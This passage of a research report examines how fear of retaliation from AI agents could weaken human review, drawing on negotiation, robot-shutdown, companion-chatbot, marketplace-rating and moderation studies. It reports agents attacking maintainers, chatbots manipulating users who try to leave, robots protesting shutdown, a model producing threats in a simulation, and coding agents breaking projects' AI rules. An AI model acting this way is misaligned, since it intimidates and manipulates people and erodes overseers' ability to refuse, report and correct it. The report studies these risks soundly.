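Between the first round and the last, students lowered their demands by an average of 151 points against the angry computer, 100 against the neutral one and 48 against the happy one. The difference between angry and happy was clear, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but the difference between angry and neutral was about 0.4 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.159). Only the comparison with the neutral computer can show whether anger led students to concede more, because they may have demanded more from a computer that seemed happy. Emotions shown in text and in faces had similar effects, which is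 relevant to agents on GitHub because they communicate in text.

The researchers also excluded 24 students who reached a deal before the sixth round. Earlier studies had done the same, on the grounds that such people were probably not taking the task seriously. But someone trying to placate an angry opponent might also settle early, so this rule could have removed some of the people who gave in most.

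### Who is behind the anger?

Two years later, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, repeated the negotiation with 78 people and analyzed the data from 72 of them. They told some participants that a computer program controlled the face on the screen and others that another participant did. Everyone actually faced the same program.

| What participants believed | Average concession to a neutral face | Average concession to an angry face |
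| --- | --- | --- |
| Another participant controlled it | 102 points | 287 points |
| A computer controlled it | 157 points | 167 points |

Anger had a large effect on people who thought they were facing a person (r = 0.50) and almost none on those who thought they were facing a computer (r = 0.03). The researchers tested the two groups separately and didn't report whether the effects differed. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests the effects did differ (p ≈ 0.02), but with fewer than 80 participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

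This doesn't contradict the 2011 experiment, which also found no reliable advantage for anger over a neutral display. De Melo and colleagues later added that participants in the earlier experiment may have been unsure what they were facing, because the characters had names like "Ethan".

They suggest that displays of emotion work by revealing what someone believes and intends, and that people make less effort to work this out when they face a computer. This is compatible with *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, de Melo and colleagues, 2011), which found that agents' displays of emotion had little influence on people's decisions when the displays carried no useful new information.

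A maintainer who is certain that an angry comment came from software acting alone may therefore be unmoved by it. But maintainers often can't tell whether an account belongs to a person, and even an obvious agent may have an operator who really is angry. In those cases, maintainers may react more like the participants who believed their opponent was human.

Research on human negotiation gives two reasons to expect anger to work less well on maintainers. According to de Melo and colleagues, Steinel and colleagues found that anger won concessions when it was directed at the other side's offer but not when it was directed at the person. The matplotlib agent's post was directed at the person. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) also cites Sinaceur and Tiedens's finding that anger worked only on people with poor alternatives to a deal. Students who walked away from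 the phone negotiation lost all their points, but a maintainer can usually close a pull request without harming the project.

When people negotiated twice with someone who was angry only the first time, they kept conceding the second time, apparently because they now thought of that person as tough. The participants could not refuse the second negotiation. Even so, an agent that had made one well-known attack might get gentler treatment from reviewers long after it stopped being hostile.

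### Bargaining with AI in 2026

The characters in these experiments were scripted faces. People may see more of a mind in a modern agent that can research them and write a personal attack. Vaccaro and Curhan describe mixed evidence on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones.

A large recent experiment shows that people still treat AI less generously than humans. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each group played ten rounds, and the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all were human.

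When people labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, their opening offers averaged 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". In the mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round (d = 0.44). They were slightly more likely to be left out of deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

If people generally feared AI opponents, the players should have offered them more. But these players had little to fear, since the worst an opponent could do was exclude them, and nobody displayed anger. The gap was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person, so knowing that an agent has an operator may do little to make people more generous towards it.

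In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had language models haggle with each other over real products and instructed some of them to act angry. Sellers cut their prices steeply for angry buyers, but those buyers mostly rejected the offers and closed only 0.39% of deals, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people respond to anger, but it suggests that conceding to an agent instructed to act angry may not end the dispute.

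### Robots that give orders and punish

Much of the research on obedience to machines uses robots, and the results conflict. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) cites one study in which people complied more when a robot used coercive language than when it offered a reward, and another in which people complied more with negative language than with positive language.

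Punishment worked less well. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with a robot's punishments and might not accept its authority to punish them. In a study by Cormier and colleagues, people who had to do a tedious computer task protested more when a robot ran the experiment than when a person did.

Studies that varied a robot's apparent authority have produced conflicting results. Sembroski and colleagues found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, while Saunderson and Nejat found that people complied more with a robot that had no authority.

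Coercive wording could work without frightening anyone, since a blunt order is easy to understand and may sound urgent. And people who deny a robot's right to punish them may still fear what it can do, just as someone can hand a mugger their wallet without thinking the mugger has a right to it. An AI agent normally has no authority over a maintainer. Jois and Wagner's result therefore suggests that maintainers would resent an agent's attempt to punish them, but they might still fear a damaging post.

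### Robots that people have to switch off

A robot can also make people hesitate by seeming vulnerable. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had a robot protest emotionally when people were about to switch it off. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) reports that people who heard the protest tended to see the robot as more human-like and to leave it on. Other researchers found that people hesitated more before switching off a robot that was intelligent and agreeable.

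Oberlender and Erel's own experiment shows that a machine can produce such feelings without pleading or even looking human. Forty students spent about two minutes sorting screws while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were interested in their work. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of them, all its motors cut out at once and it collapsed, while for the other half it slowly folded itself up before shutting down.

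When the arm collapsed, 17 of 20 students described the shutdown in negative terms, such as "dying", compared with 3 of 20 when it folded up. One student who saw the collapse called it "tragic".

These students had already pressed the switch, so their discomfort didn't stop them from doing what the researcher asked. But it could affect someone who has to shut down an agent repeatedly or who expects to feel bad about doing it. A developer could reduce that discomfort with a gentler shutdown, but that wouldn't help someone who feared retaliation.

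### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or romantic partners, often pressure users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by sending each one 200 goodbyes after short conversations. A language model wrote the user's side. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% to 59% depending on the app. The sixth app, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

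The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The bot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Bot's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages | Effect on messages (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
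| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | — |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.43 |

All five messages kept people talking, but most people didn't change their minds about leaving. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which the participant replied to a manipulative message. In 75.4% of these, the participant said again that they were leaving.

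Of the participants who replied to the description of the arm-grab, 43.5% were polite, and some offered to talk again later. But 32.6% reacted negatively, with replies such as "weirdo" and "Are you threatening me?" A participant whose bot had pleaded with them wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Forceful messages could also lose the company users. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Ratings averaged 74 out of 100 after the arm-grab and 70 after the plea, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The hint about one more thing, which had kept people talking the longest, didn't raise the ratings.

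A maintainer who answers an angry agent one last time may be in a similar position. They don't intend to reopen the pull request, but each courteous reply gives the agent something new to respond to.

### A robot that people ignored

The clearest example of people disregarding a machine's objections comes from an experiment about something else. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) placed a 58-centimetre humanoid robot on a table at a New Zealand university, where it offered a cookie to passers-by who didn't know they were in a study. An experimenter controlled the robot from nearby.

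Twenty-one people took cookies without waiting for an offer, and nine touched the robot. Eight of those nine pressed its power button repeatedly. The robot responded with "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission". Two people left quickly when they heard this, but most of the others were amused and kept touching it until the experimenters had to step in. Nobody behaved this way toward a man offering the same cookies.

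People also found the robot easier to ignore. The researchers counted 388 people who noticed the robot's greeting and walked on, compared with 17 who did the same to the man. Some of the 388 may not have realised the robot was addressing them. Three people seemed frightened and turned back or kept well away from it.

The main experiment found that suspicion made people refuse. People offered $2 along with the cookie were less likely to accept than those offered just a cookie. Of the 60 people who received the $2 offer from the robot in person, 28 mentioned suspicions, such as that someone might have poisoned the cookies, compared with 7 of the 56 who were offered just a cookie.

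These people could refuse a suspicious offer by walking away, and a small robot on a table couldn't follow them. Lebrun and colleagues recorded the touching and stealing as a side observation and didn't interview the people who did it, so it isn't clear why those people found the robot's objections funny, though its powerlessness is a plausible reason. Someone who laughs at the robot's objections might still take seriously an agent that could publish a post about them.

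### Fear, pity, politeness or curiosity?

De Freitas and colleagues' first chatbot experiment best separates the possible causes. Participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt after the bot's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers could then check which of these accounted for the extra conversation.

Curiosity explained much of the response to the bot's hint about one more thing. Every reply to the hint that the researchers read showed interest in what the bot would say. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect didn't depend on people having time to become attached to the bot. A maintainer who keeps talking to a strange agent may likewise just want to see what it does next.

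Ratings of guilt explained none of the effects, even when the bot pleaded. This is evidence against pity as a cause, but only among people who had spent a quarter of an hour with the bot. Pity better explains the results with the robot that objected to being switched off. In a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, which Oberlender and Erel summarise, people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on, and people with negative attitudes were more likely to switch it off. Fear would more naturally have produced the opposite pattern, although disliking robots isn't the same as fearing them.

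Many of the replies were polite, but the researchers inferred this from people's wording and didn't ask them about it. They can't tell whether someone was polite by habit or was being careful not to provoke the bot.

Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which suggests that they were sending quick protests. The length of a reply is therefore a poor measure of appeasement, because a maintainer who writes 600 words to an agent might be trying to placate it or might be annoyed.

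The questionnaire didn't measure fear, and the bot couldn't have hurt anyone who left. The negotiation experiments don't isolate fear either. They show that people respond differently to anger depending on whether they think it comes from a person, but participants who conceded may have done so as a strategy to get a deal.

To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would need to compare how reviewers respond to the same angry message from an agent that can publish posts and from one that can't.

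## How fear of retaliation changes reviews and approvals

Maintainers can rarely be certain that a pull request is bad, so fear can lead them to approve more doubtful ones without approving any they know to be harmful. A simple model gives an idea of how many more.

### The refusal threshold

Suppose a reviewer thinks a submission has probability b of being bad. Approving a bad submission causes the reviewer a loss of D, such as the time spent repairing the damage. Refusing a good one causes a loss of V, the value of the work to the project. Refusing any submission also adds an expected loss of qL from retaliation.

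Approving then costs the reviewer bD on average, and refusing costs (1 − b)V + qL. The reviewer does better to refuse when

b > (V + qL) / (D + V)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, and the reviewer refuses any submission whose chance of being bad exceeds it. If D is 10, V is 2 and the reviewer expects no retaliation, the threshold is 2/12, or 17%. If the reviewer expects a 10% chance of retaliation, with a loss of 30 if it happens, qL is 3 and the threshold rises to 5/12, or 42%. If a pull request has a 30% chance of being bad, the reviewer would refuse it in the first case and approve it in the second.

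The table shows how this affects 1,000 submissions whose chances of being bad are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so about 500 are bad.

| Expected cost of refusal (qL) | Refusal threshold | Bad submissions approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17% | 14 |
| 0.06 | 17% | 15 |
| 3 | 42% | 87 |
| 6 | 67% | 222 |
| 10 | 100% | 500 |

Bad approvals rise faster than the threshold, because each increase lets in more submissions, and these are worse than the ones the reviewer already accepted. The reviewer refuses nothing once the loss they expect from retaliation (qL) is at least as large as the loss they would bear from bad work (D).

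In the second row, q is one in 500, which is probably still too high for agents, and fear makes almost no difference. For the threshold to reach 42% at this q, the reviewer would have to expect a loss of 1,500, which is 150 times their loss from a bad approval. So fear should distort reviews mainly when people greatly overestimate q or have an unusual amount to lose.

The model leaves out some of the reviewer's options, such as softening the refusal. Suppose writing a friendlier message lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.5 and halves q. The threshold then falls from 42% to 33%, so over-explaining could help a frightened reviewer refuse more bad work. That depends on whether friendlier refusals lower q, and there is little evidence that they do.

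### Who pays for a bad approval

D includes only the harm to the reviewer. A bug in a plotting library might take up an afternoon of its maintainer's time and do far more harm to the library's users.

Suppose a submission has a 30% chance of being bad, and approving a bad one does 100 units of damage, 10 to the reviewer and 90 to the users. Approving the submission does the reviewer 3 units of damage on average. Refusing it does them 4.4, of which 1.4 comes from the good work they might be turning away and 3 from expected retaliation. A self-interested reviewer therefore approves it, which spares them 1.4 units but does the users 27 on average.

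If a reviewer cared about users' losses as much as their own, the threat would raise their threshold from 2% to 5%. It raises the self-interested reviewer's threshold by 25 percentage points. Most volunteers care about the people who use their software, so they probably fall in between. But an attack would immediately harm one named person, while the damage from a bug is spread across strangers who may never learn who approved the code.

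### Retaliation on eBay

The auction site eBay provides unusually good evidence about fear of retaliation, because it changed its rules so that sellers could no longer see every complaint. Until 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. A seller who received a bad rating could give the buyer one in return.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a rating that was negative, neutral or later withdrawn, the seller went second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one from the buyer, but about three days after receiving a positive rating.

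In 2007, eBay let buyers add a second set of ratings, from one to five, and showed sellers only the averages. Researchers could then compare each buyer's public and secret ratings. About 15% of buyers who secretly gave a seller the lowest score gave a positive rating in public, as did 30% of those who secretly gave the second-lowest score. This is consistent with fear of retaliation, since buyers with a milder grievance have less reason to risk it.

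Buyers had reason to fear retaliation. Sellers retaliated 46.8% of the time when a buyer gave the lowest secret score and a negative public rating, but 0.4% of the time when the buyer gave the same secret score and a positive public rating. The 46.8% figure estimates q for an open complaint, and it is far higher than anything the record supports for AI agents. Some buyers may have hidden their complaints to spare the seller's feelings, so the 15% and 30% don't measure fear alone.

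Bolton and colleagues tested the effect of the rating rules by having 192 students trade in a laboratory market for 60 rounds. Sellers received the money first and then chose the quality of what they delivered. With the original rules, the students achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding a secret rating increased those gains by 27%. Hiding both sides' ratings until each had submitted one increased them by 16%, which could have been due to chance.

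Buyers condemned very poor goods and praised perfect ones whether or not sellers could retaliate, but they were tougher on goods of 40% to 99% quality when sellers couldn't. If reviewers behave similarly, fear will rarely make them approve an obviously terrible pull request, but it will make them more lenient with mediocre ones.

Less than 1.2% of rating pairs on eBay were retaliatory. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation still distorted the whole system, because many unhappy buyers said nothing or waited for the seller to rate first. They cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, far more than the public ratings indicated. So a small number of attacks on maintainers doesn't mean that few maintainers are holding back.

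In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan) found that marketplace quality then improved. It attributes 49% to 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers providing better service. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) also found that buyers became more satisfied after eBay reduced the bias in their ratings, but it found no increase in sellers leaving. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a poor seller can lose market share without leaving.

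### Smaller effects on Airbnb

Removing the chance to retaliate made less difference on the home-rental site Airbnb. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes an experiment in which some hosts and guests could read the other's review before writing their own. For the rest, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had submitted one or the review period had ended.

When reviews were hidden, guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, apparently because fewer of them were retaliating against hosts who had criticized them. Guests were 12% more likely to write something negative, and hosts were 17% more likely. But the average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%. Either few guests had been holding back serious complaints out of fear, or most of those who had were still holding them back for another reason.

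Pity can also make reviewers lenient. On the freelance platform Upwork, 80.7% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014. Holtz and Fradkin attribute this partly to clients feeling bad about harming a freelancer's prospects. Clients' private ratings did not rise in the same way. A maintainer who believes a beginner is behind an agent's account could be lenient for the same reason, and protecting the maintainer from retaliation wouldn't change that.

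More candid reviews also didn't visibly improve the Airbnb market. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found less retaliation and lower ratings, but no sign that the change helped users avoid bad hosts or guests. One of them later wrote in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that they had found no effect on market outcomes even with large samples. A more candid report about an AI agent may likewise achieve little unless someone acts on it.

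David Antonioni found similar leniency at work in a 1994 experiment. Employees who rated their managers by name gave more favourable ratings than those who did so anonymously. Fear of offending the boss is an obvious explanation, but people may also be fairer, or just kinder, when their names are attached to what they write. The experiment can't show which ratings were more accurate.

### Silver or lead

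The ratings studies involve small stakes. At the other extreme, Colombian drug cartels used to ask new judges and officials "Plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models such offers. The model also covers lawsuits and media smear campaigns, which are much closer to what an AI agent could do to a maintainer.

In the model, an official who does a corrupt favour suffers a loss c, such as guilt or the risk of being caught. A group that can only bribe has to pay at least c. If it can also threaten a punishment that would harm the official by p, a bribe of c − p is enough. For example, an official who would need $10,000 to do a favour will do it for $6,000 if refusing would bring $4,000 worth of harm. Whether the official accepts or refuses, they end up $4,000 worse off than if the group had never made contact.

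The group punishes the official only when the official refuses, so if its threats nearly always work, it uses few resources on punishment. This makes it worthwhile for more groups to try to influence officials. Threats also make public office less attractive, and in the model the most able people choose other careers because they have the best alternatives.

Agents make smear campaigns easy to run, so by analogy with the model, more operators could find pressure worth trying, and skilled volunteers might stop reviewing. Unlike an official in the model, a maintainer can avoid the punishment by having a colleague deliver the refusal.

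Dal Bó and colleagues report that in June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign, threatening them with kidnapping or death. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two mayors had been killed. One former guerrilla called the threats "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic". About one in 230 of the threatened mayors was killed, which suggests a low q, but the rate would probably have been higher if nobody had resigned. L was a person's life, so even a small q made resigning reasonable.

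Resigning isn't the same as approving something bad, but those mayors' resignations show that a threat can remove a reviewer altogether. When Colombian judicial employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars, not higher pay.

Higher pay can increase the danger. *Plata y Plomo*, published in February 2026, compared Italian municipalities on either side of a cutoff at which local politicians' pay rises. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but they also suffered more criminal attacks. The American Economic Association's summary explains that criminal groups shifted from bribery to violence. The refusal threshold is calculated with a fixed q, but these results suggest that stricter reviewers may face more retaliation. A company that rewards staff for refusing bad work from agents may therefore also need to protect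 those staff.

None of these studies involved AI agents, which may lack the motives and powers of criminals and eBay sellers. But the studies do show that people sometimes hide what they really think when someone can punish them for saying it. How often they do this depends heavily on the threat. The effect on Airbnb was small, while nearly half the threatened mayors in Colombia did it.

### What would happen to oversight of agents

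The most direct harm would be reviewers approving bad work. The model predicts this, but it didn't happen in the best-documented cases. The matplotlib maintainers rejected the agent's code, and the maintainer in AISI's test refused the malicious code.

A threat can also backfire by making the work look worse. Suppose a maintainer thinks a pull request has a 20% chance of being bad, and would refuse anything above 17%. When the agent threatens to write about them, that threshold rises to 42%, which is enough for them to approve the request. But if the threat also makes them suspect that the agent is hiding something in its code, they may raise their estimate to 50% and refuse anyway. An agent that makes no threats but is known to have attacked someone else might gain more from a nervous reviewer, provided the attack didn't also make the reviewer distrust its code.

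People who fear retaliation from an agent may write milder reports about it. A maintainer could describe a threat as "a misunderstanding with an automated account", much as some eBay buyers rate a terrible purchase positively. Researchers have observed this softening in ratings between people, but it is only a prediction for reports about agents.

Fear may also stop people from reporting an agent at all, and a modest change in individual behaviour could have a large effect. For example, ten maintainers might each see the same agent misbehave on a site that investigates after three reports. If each maintainer has a 50% chance of reporting the agent, the chance of an investigation is about 95%. If fear lowers each maintainer's chance to 20%, the chance of an investigation falls to 32%, even though each maintainer may feel that one missing report hardly matters.

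Missing reports would also make q harder to estimate, because reviewers would have to guess at the danger from a few famous cases. We don't know whether fear has already kept people from reporting incidents, and a low number of reports could also mean that little has happened.

### Could fear reward threatening agents?

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of model output, so biased judgements can affect how later models behave. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, which they haven't measured. A tired overseer accepts an agent's plan because it reads smoothly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training then favours plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer has even less reason to look closely. This loop starts with fatigue and overreliance rather than fear.

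Fear could start a similar loop that rewards threats. Suppose maintainers reverse 2% of their refusals when an agent replies politely and 4% when it threatens them. Training the agent only to get its code accepted would then make threats more common, even though 96% of them fail. If maintainers never reversed a refusal after a threat, the same training would make threats rarer.

Approvals won through threats would teach an agent to make more threats only if the developer trained on approvals from real projects and connected each approval to the threat that came before it. Penalties for threats elsewhere in training would also have to be too weak to outweigh the reward. Most developers try to train their models not to threaten people, so they would probably notice this feedback loop before it went far if the threats were crude. Subtler pressure, such as a polite mention of the agent's large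 readership, may be harder to catch.

Claude's behaviour in Anthropic's simulated business competition suggests that training can produce threats nobody wanted. But frightened human reviewers played no part in that case, so the idea that appeasing a model makes it more threatening is still only an inference.

Fear would also be hard to correct for in the training data. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address a different problem, in which people give good ratings because they misunderstand what an AI did. In one well-known case, evaluators watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré treat a rating as a sum over the features a person cares about, such as whether the hand holds the ball:

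rating = sum of (how strongly the person believes the feature is present × how much they value it)

A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can work out what they value. Here, the evaluators wanted the ball to be grasped, so the developer should reward real grasping.

This method fails when a reviewer is afraid, because the reviewer understands what happened but misreports what they think of it. Suppose a reviewer values working code at +5 and a threat at −4. They see that a submission doesn't work and comes with a threat, so their honest rating would be −4, but out of fear they rate it +1. A developer who knows that the reviewer saw both facts, and assumes the rating is honest, has to conclude that the reviewer values a threat at +1. To avoid that mistake, the developer would need to know that the reviewer was afraid, which the reviewer has good reason to hide.

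### Do people check agents less because they are afraid?

People do check agents' work less than they should, but the research from 2026 points to reasons other than fear. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The users checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task was dull or the AI had done well before, and fear of the AI was not among the reasons. Some chose not to check, while others didn't notice they had skipped checking until something went wrong.

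In a study from the same paper, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. They did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 tasks, but often they only reran the example provided or asked the agent to check itself. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. More experienced programmers did better, but even advanced ones fixed only 57% of the defects.

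These participants had nothing to fear, since the agent was their own assistant and couldn't publish anything about them. The interviews also concerned tools that people had chosen to use. It isn't surprising that nobody mentioned retaliation, and the result is weak evidence about a maintainer who has to refuse a stranger's agent.

Overconfidence and fear lead to bad approvals in different ways. An overconfident reviewer underestimates b, the chance that a submission is bad. If they think it is 5% when it is really 40%, they will approve the submission even without any fear. A frightened reviewer may estimate b correctly and still approve the submission, because fear has raised the threshold at which they would reject it. Better tests and clearer explanations would help the overconfident reviewer much more than the frightened one.

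For now, overconfidence and hurried checking are probably a bigger problem than fear. If reviewers resemble these participants, they miss most subtle defects, and fear can't make them knowingly approve a defect they haven't noticed. That could change if reviewers got better at finding defects while agents became more threatening.

It may be difficult to tell whether an organisation's reviewers are inattentive or afraid. Participants who fixed a hidden defect took an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, so a very quick approval is a reasonable warning sign of poor checking. But a frightened reviewer might take the full ten minutes, find the defect and approve the code anyway. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, but a frightened overseer could notice an error and let it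 through, which would look like inattention. Asking overseers in private what they noticed would help to distinguish fear from inattention.

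## How moderators handle hostile accounts, and what carries over to agents

Moderators of online forums regularly say no to people who may retaliate. Much of the research on them is about Reddit, a site divided into thousands of forums called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set and enforce most of the rules. Most accounts they deal with belong to people, so their experience applies to agents only by analogy. Research from 2026 directly tests how coding agents respond to the rules of open-source projects.

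### What moderators do when they expect trouble

In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one forum moderator shared a plan for handling abuse. A member had recently come out, and the moderator expected people with a grudge against the community to pick on that member. If a new account posted abuse, the other moderators were to remove it and ban the account at once, with the notice "Comments contravene our Code of Conduct". If a regular member posted abuse, the moderators were to delete the post, tell its author privately, and ask them to stay out of the thread until an administrator had reviewed the case. The moderators could lock the thread if the argument spread, and they had to log every incident.

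Under this plan, a moderator has little to argue about with users. The ban notice contains no details the user could dispute, an administrator takes over the harder cases, and colleagues can check the log to see what each moderator did.

The same moderator avoided criticising users in public. One reason was respect for people who had made an honest mistake. Another was that an offended user might end up banned and "carry out more malicious attacks". The second reason is appeasement, because the moderator expected harm and chose a gentler method to prevent it, although the abusive post was still removed.

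Other moderators respond to hostility by explaining less. In a MetaFilter discussion, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a moderator of two subreddits with about 175,000 and 50,000 subscribers described becoming more selective about giving reasons "in the interests of time and sanity", since some users argued with every decision and others replied with obscenities. Another had decided that "Reasons are for reasonable people", and a third had stopped giving reasons after the first few deletions.

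Hostility therefore made these moderators less likely to over-explain their decisions. None mentioned leaving up a post they would otherwise have removed. But their recollections are weak evidence about how harassment affects moderators' decisions, because they come from only a few people, and a moderator who had backed down out of fear might not have admitted it there.

Moderators can also face hostility for ordinary quality control. In *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, Gilbert (2020) studied the volunteers who run r/AskHistorians, a subreddit with strict standards for answers, and found that people often interpret visible removals as censorship. The matplotlib agent made a similar accusation when it called the closing of a pull request gatekeeping.

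### Does explaining a removal prevent the next one?

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine what users did after a moderator removed one of their posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over explanations from bots.

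One of the MetaFilter moderators said that explaining every removal would lead to 20% fewer removals, but objected that this wouldn't reduce moderators' workload. Suppose a moderator removes 100 posts a month, and explaining every removal would cut this to 80. The moderator would make 20 fewer removals but have to give 80 explanations, so the total work would fall only if an explanation took less than a quarter as long as a removal. If removing a post takes a minute, each explanation has to take less than 15 seconds, which is enough time to pick a standard message from a menu but not to write one.

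Another commenter suspected that moderators explain mainly when they sense it will go well. If so, some of the users who got explanations would have behaved better anyway, and the benefit of explaining is smaller than it looks.

Many Reddit users don't understand why their posts were removed, and explanations seem to help. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Of these, 37% did not understand why their post had been removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

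Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found similar evidence when they followed about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts, as reported in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). Users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received reasons or guidelines. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. Bans, by contrast, often provoke resentment and defiance.

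Longer explanations aren't necessarily better, though. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million moderation notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and estimated how likely each user was to have withdrawn (posted far less afterwards), resisted (kept breaking rules) or complied (done neither). Longer and more elaborate notices were associated with more resistance, and the link was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for problems with a user's account. Notices that explained causes, or had a warm tone, were associated with less resistance.

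Moderators may write longer notices to users who already seem likely to argue, so a long notice could be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. The results are still compatible with those of Jhaver and colleagues if knowing the reason is what helps, since the reason often fits in one sentence. But a short notice can leave the reason out. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok tells users they have violated its Community Guidelines without saying which rule they broke.

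Compliance also varied by sender. It averaged 7.8 percentage points higher after a bot's notice than after one from a shared moderator-team account, and 4.5 points higher than after one from a moderator's personal account. Withdrawal was highest after team notices. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's notice less personally and see no way to appeal to an anonymous team. But 55% of the bots' notices were about account problems, such as an account being too new, which often go away if the user waits. Bots still did better within each kind of violation, though human moderators may have handled the harder cases.

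### Do explanations work on agents?

An agent might not act on an explanation either, even though it has no pride to injure. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested this in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, using 106 real software problems from 49 open-source projects. Each project had a written rule about AI. Some banned AI contributions, while others required contributors to disclose their use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human.

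The researchers gave each agent a copy of a project, including its rules, and asked it to fix the problem and prepare a pull request. They tested four agents, each a coding program paired with a model. In some runs the agent received no help. In others, the researchers added either a reminder or a quotation of the relevant rule to a file that the agent loads automatically. If an agent broke a rule in a run without help, they then sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to fix its submission.

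Without help, the agents rarely looked for the rules, opening the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs. Depending on the agent, they disclosed their use of AI in 17% to 40% of runs and ran the required checks in 4% to 92%. No agent declined to contribute to a project that banned AI.

The feedback message worked well for some rules and badly for others. The table shows how many failed runs each agent corrected.

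| Agent | Added a truthful disclosure | Ran the required checks | Withdrew banned work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17 of 23 | 13 of 14 | 4 of 27 |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 11 of 25 | 27 of 27 | 2 of 30 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 18 of 19 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 7 of 30 |

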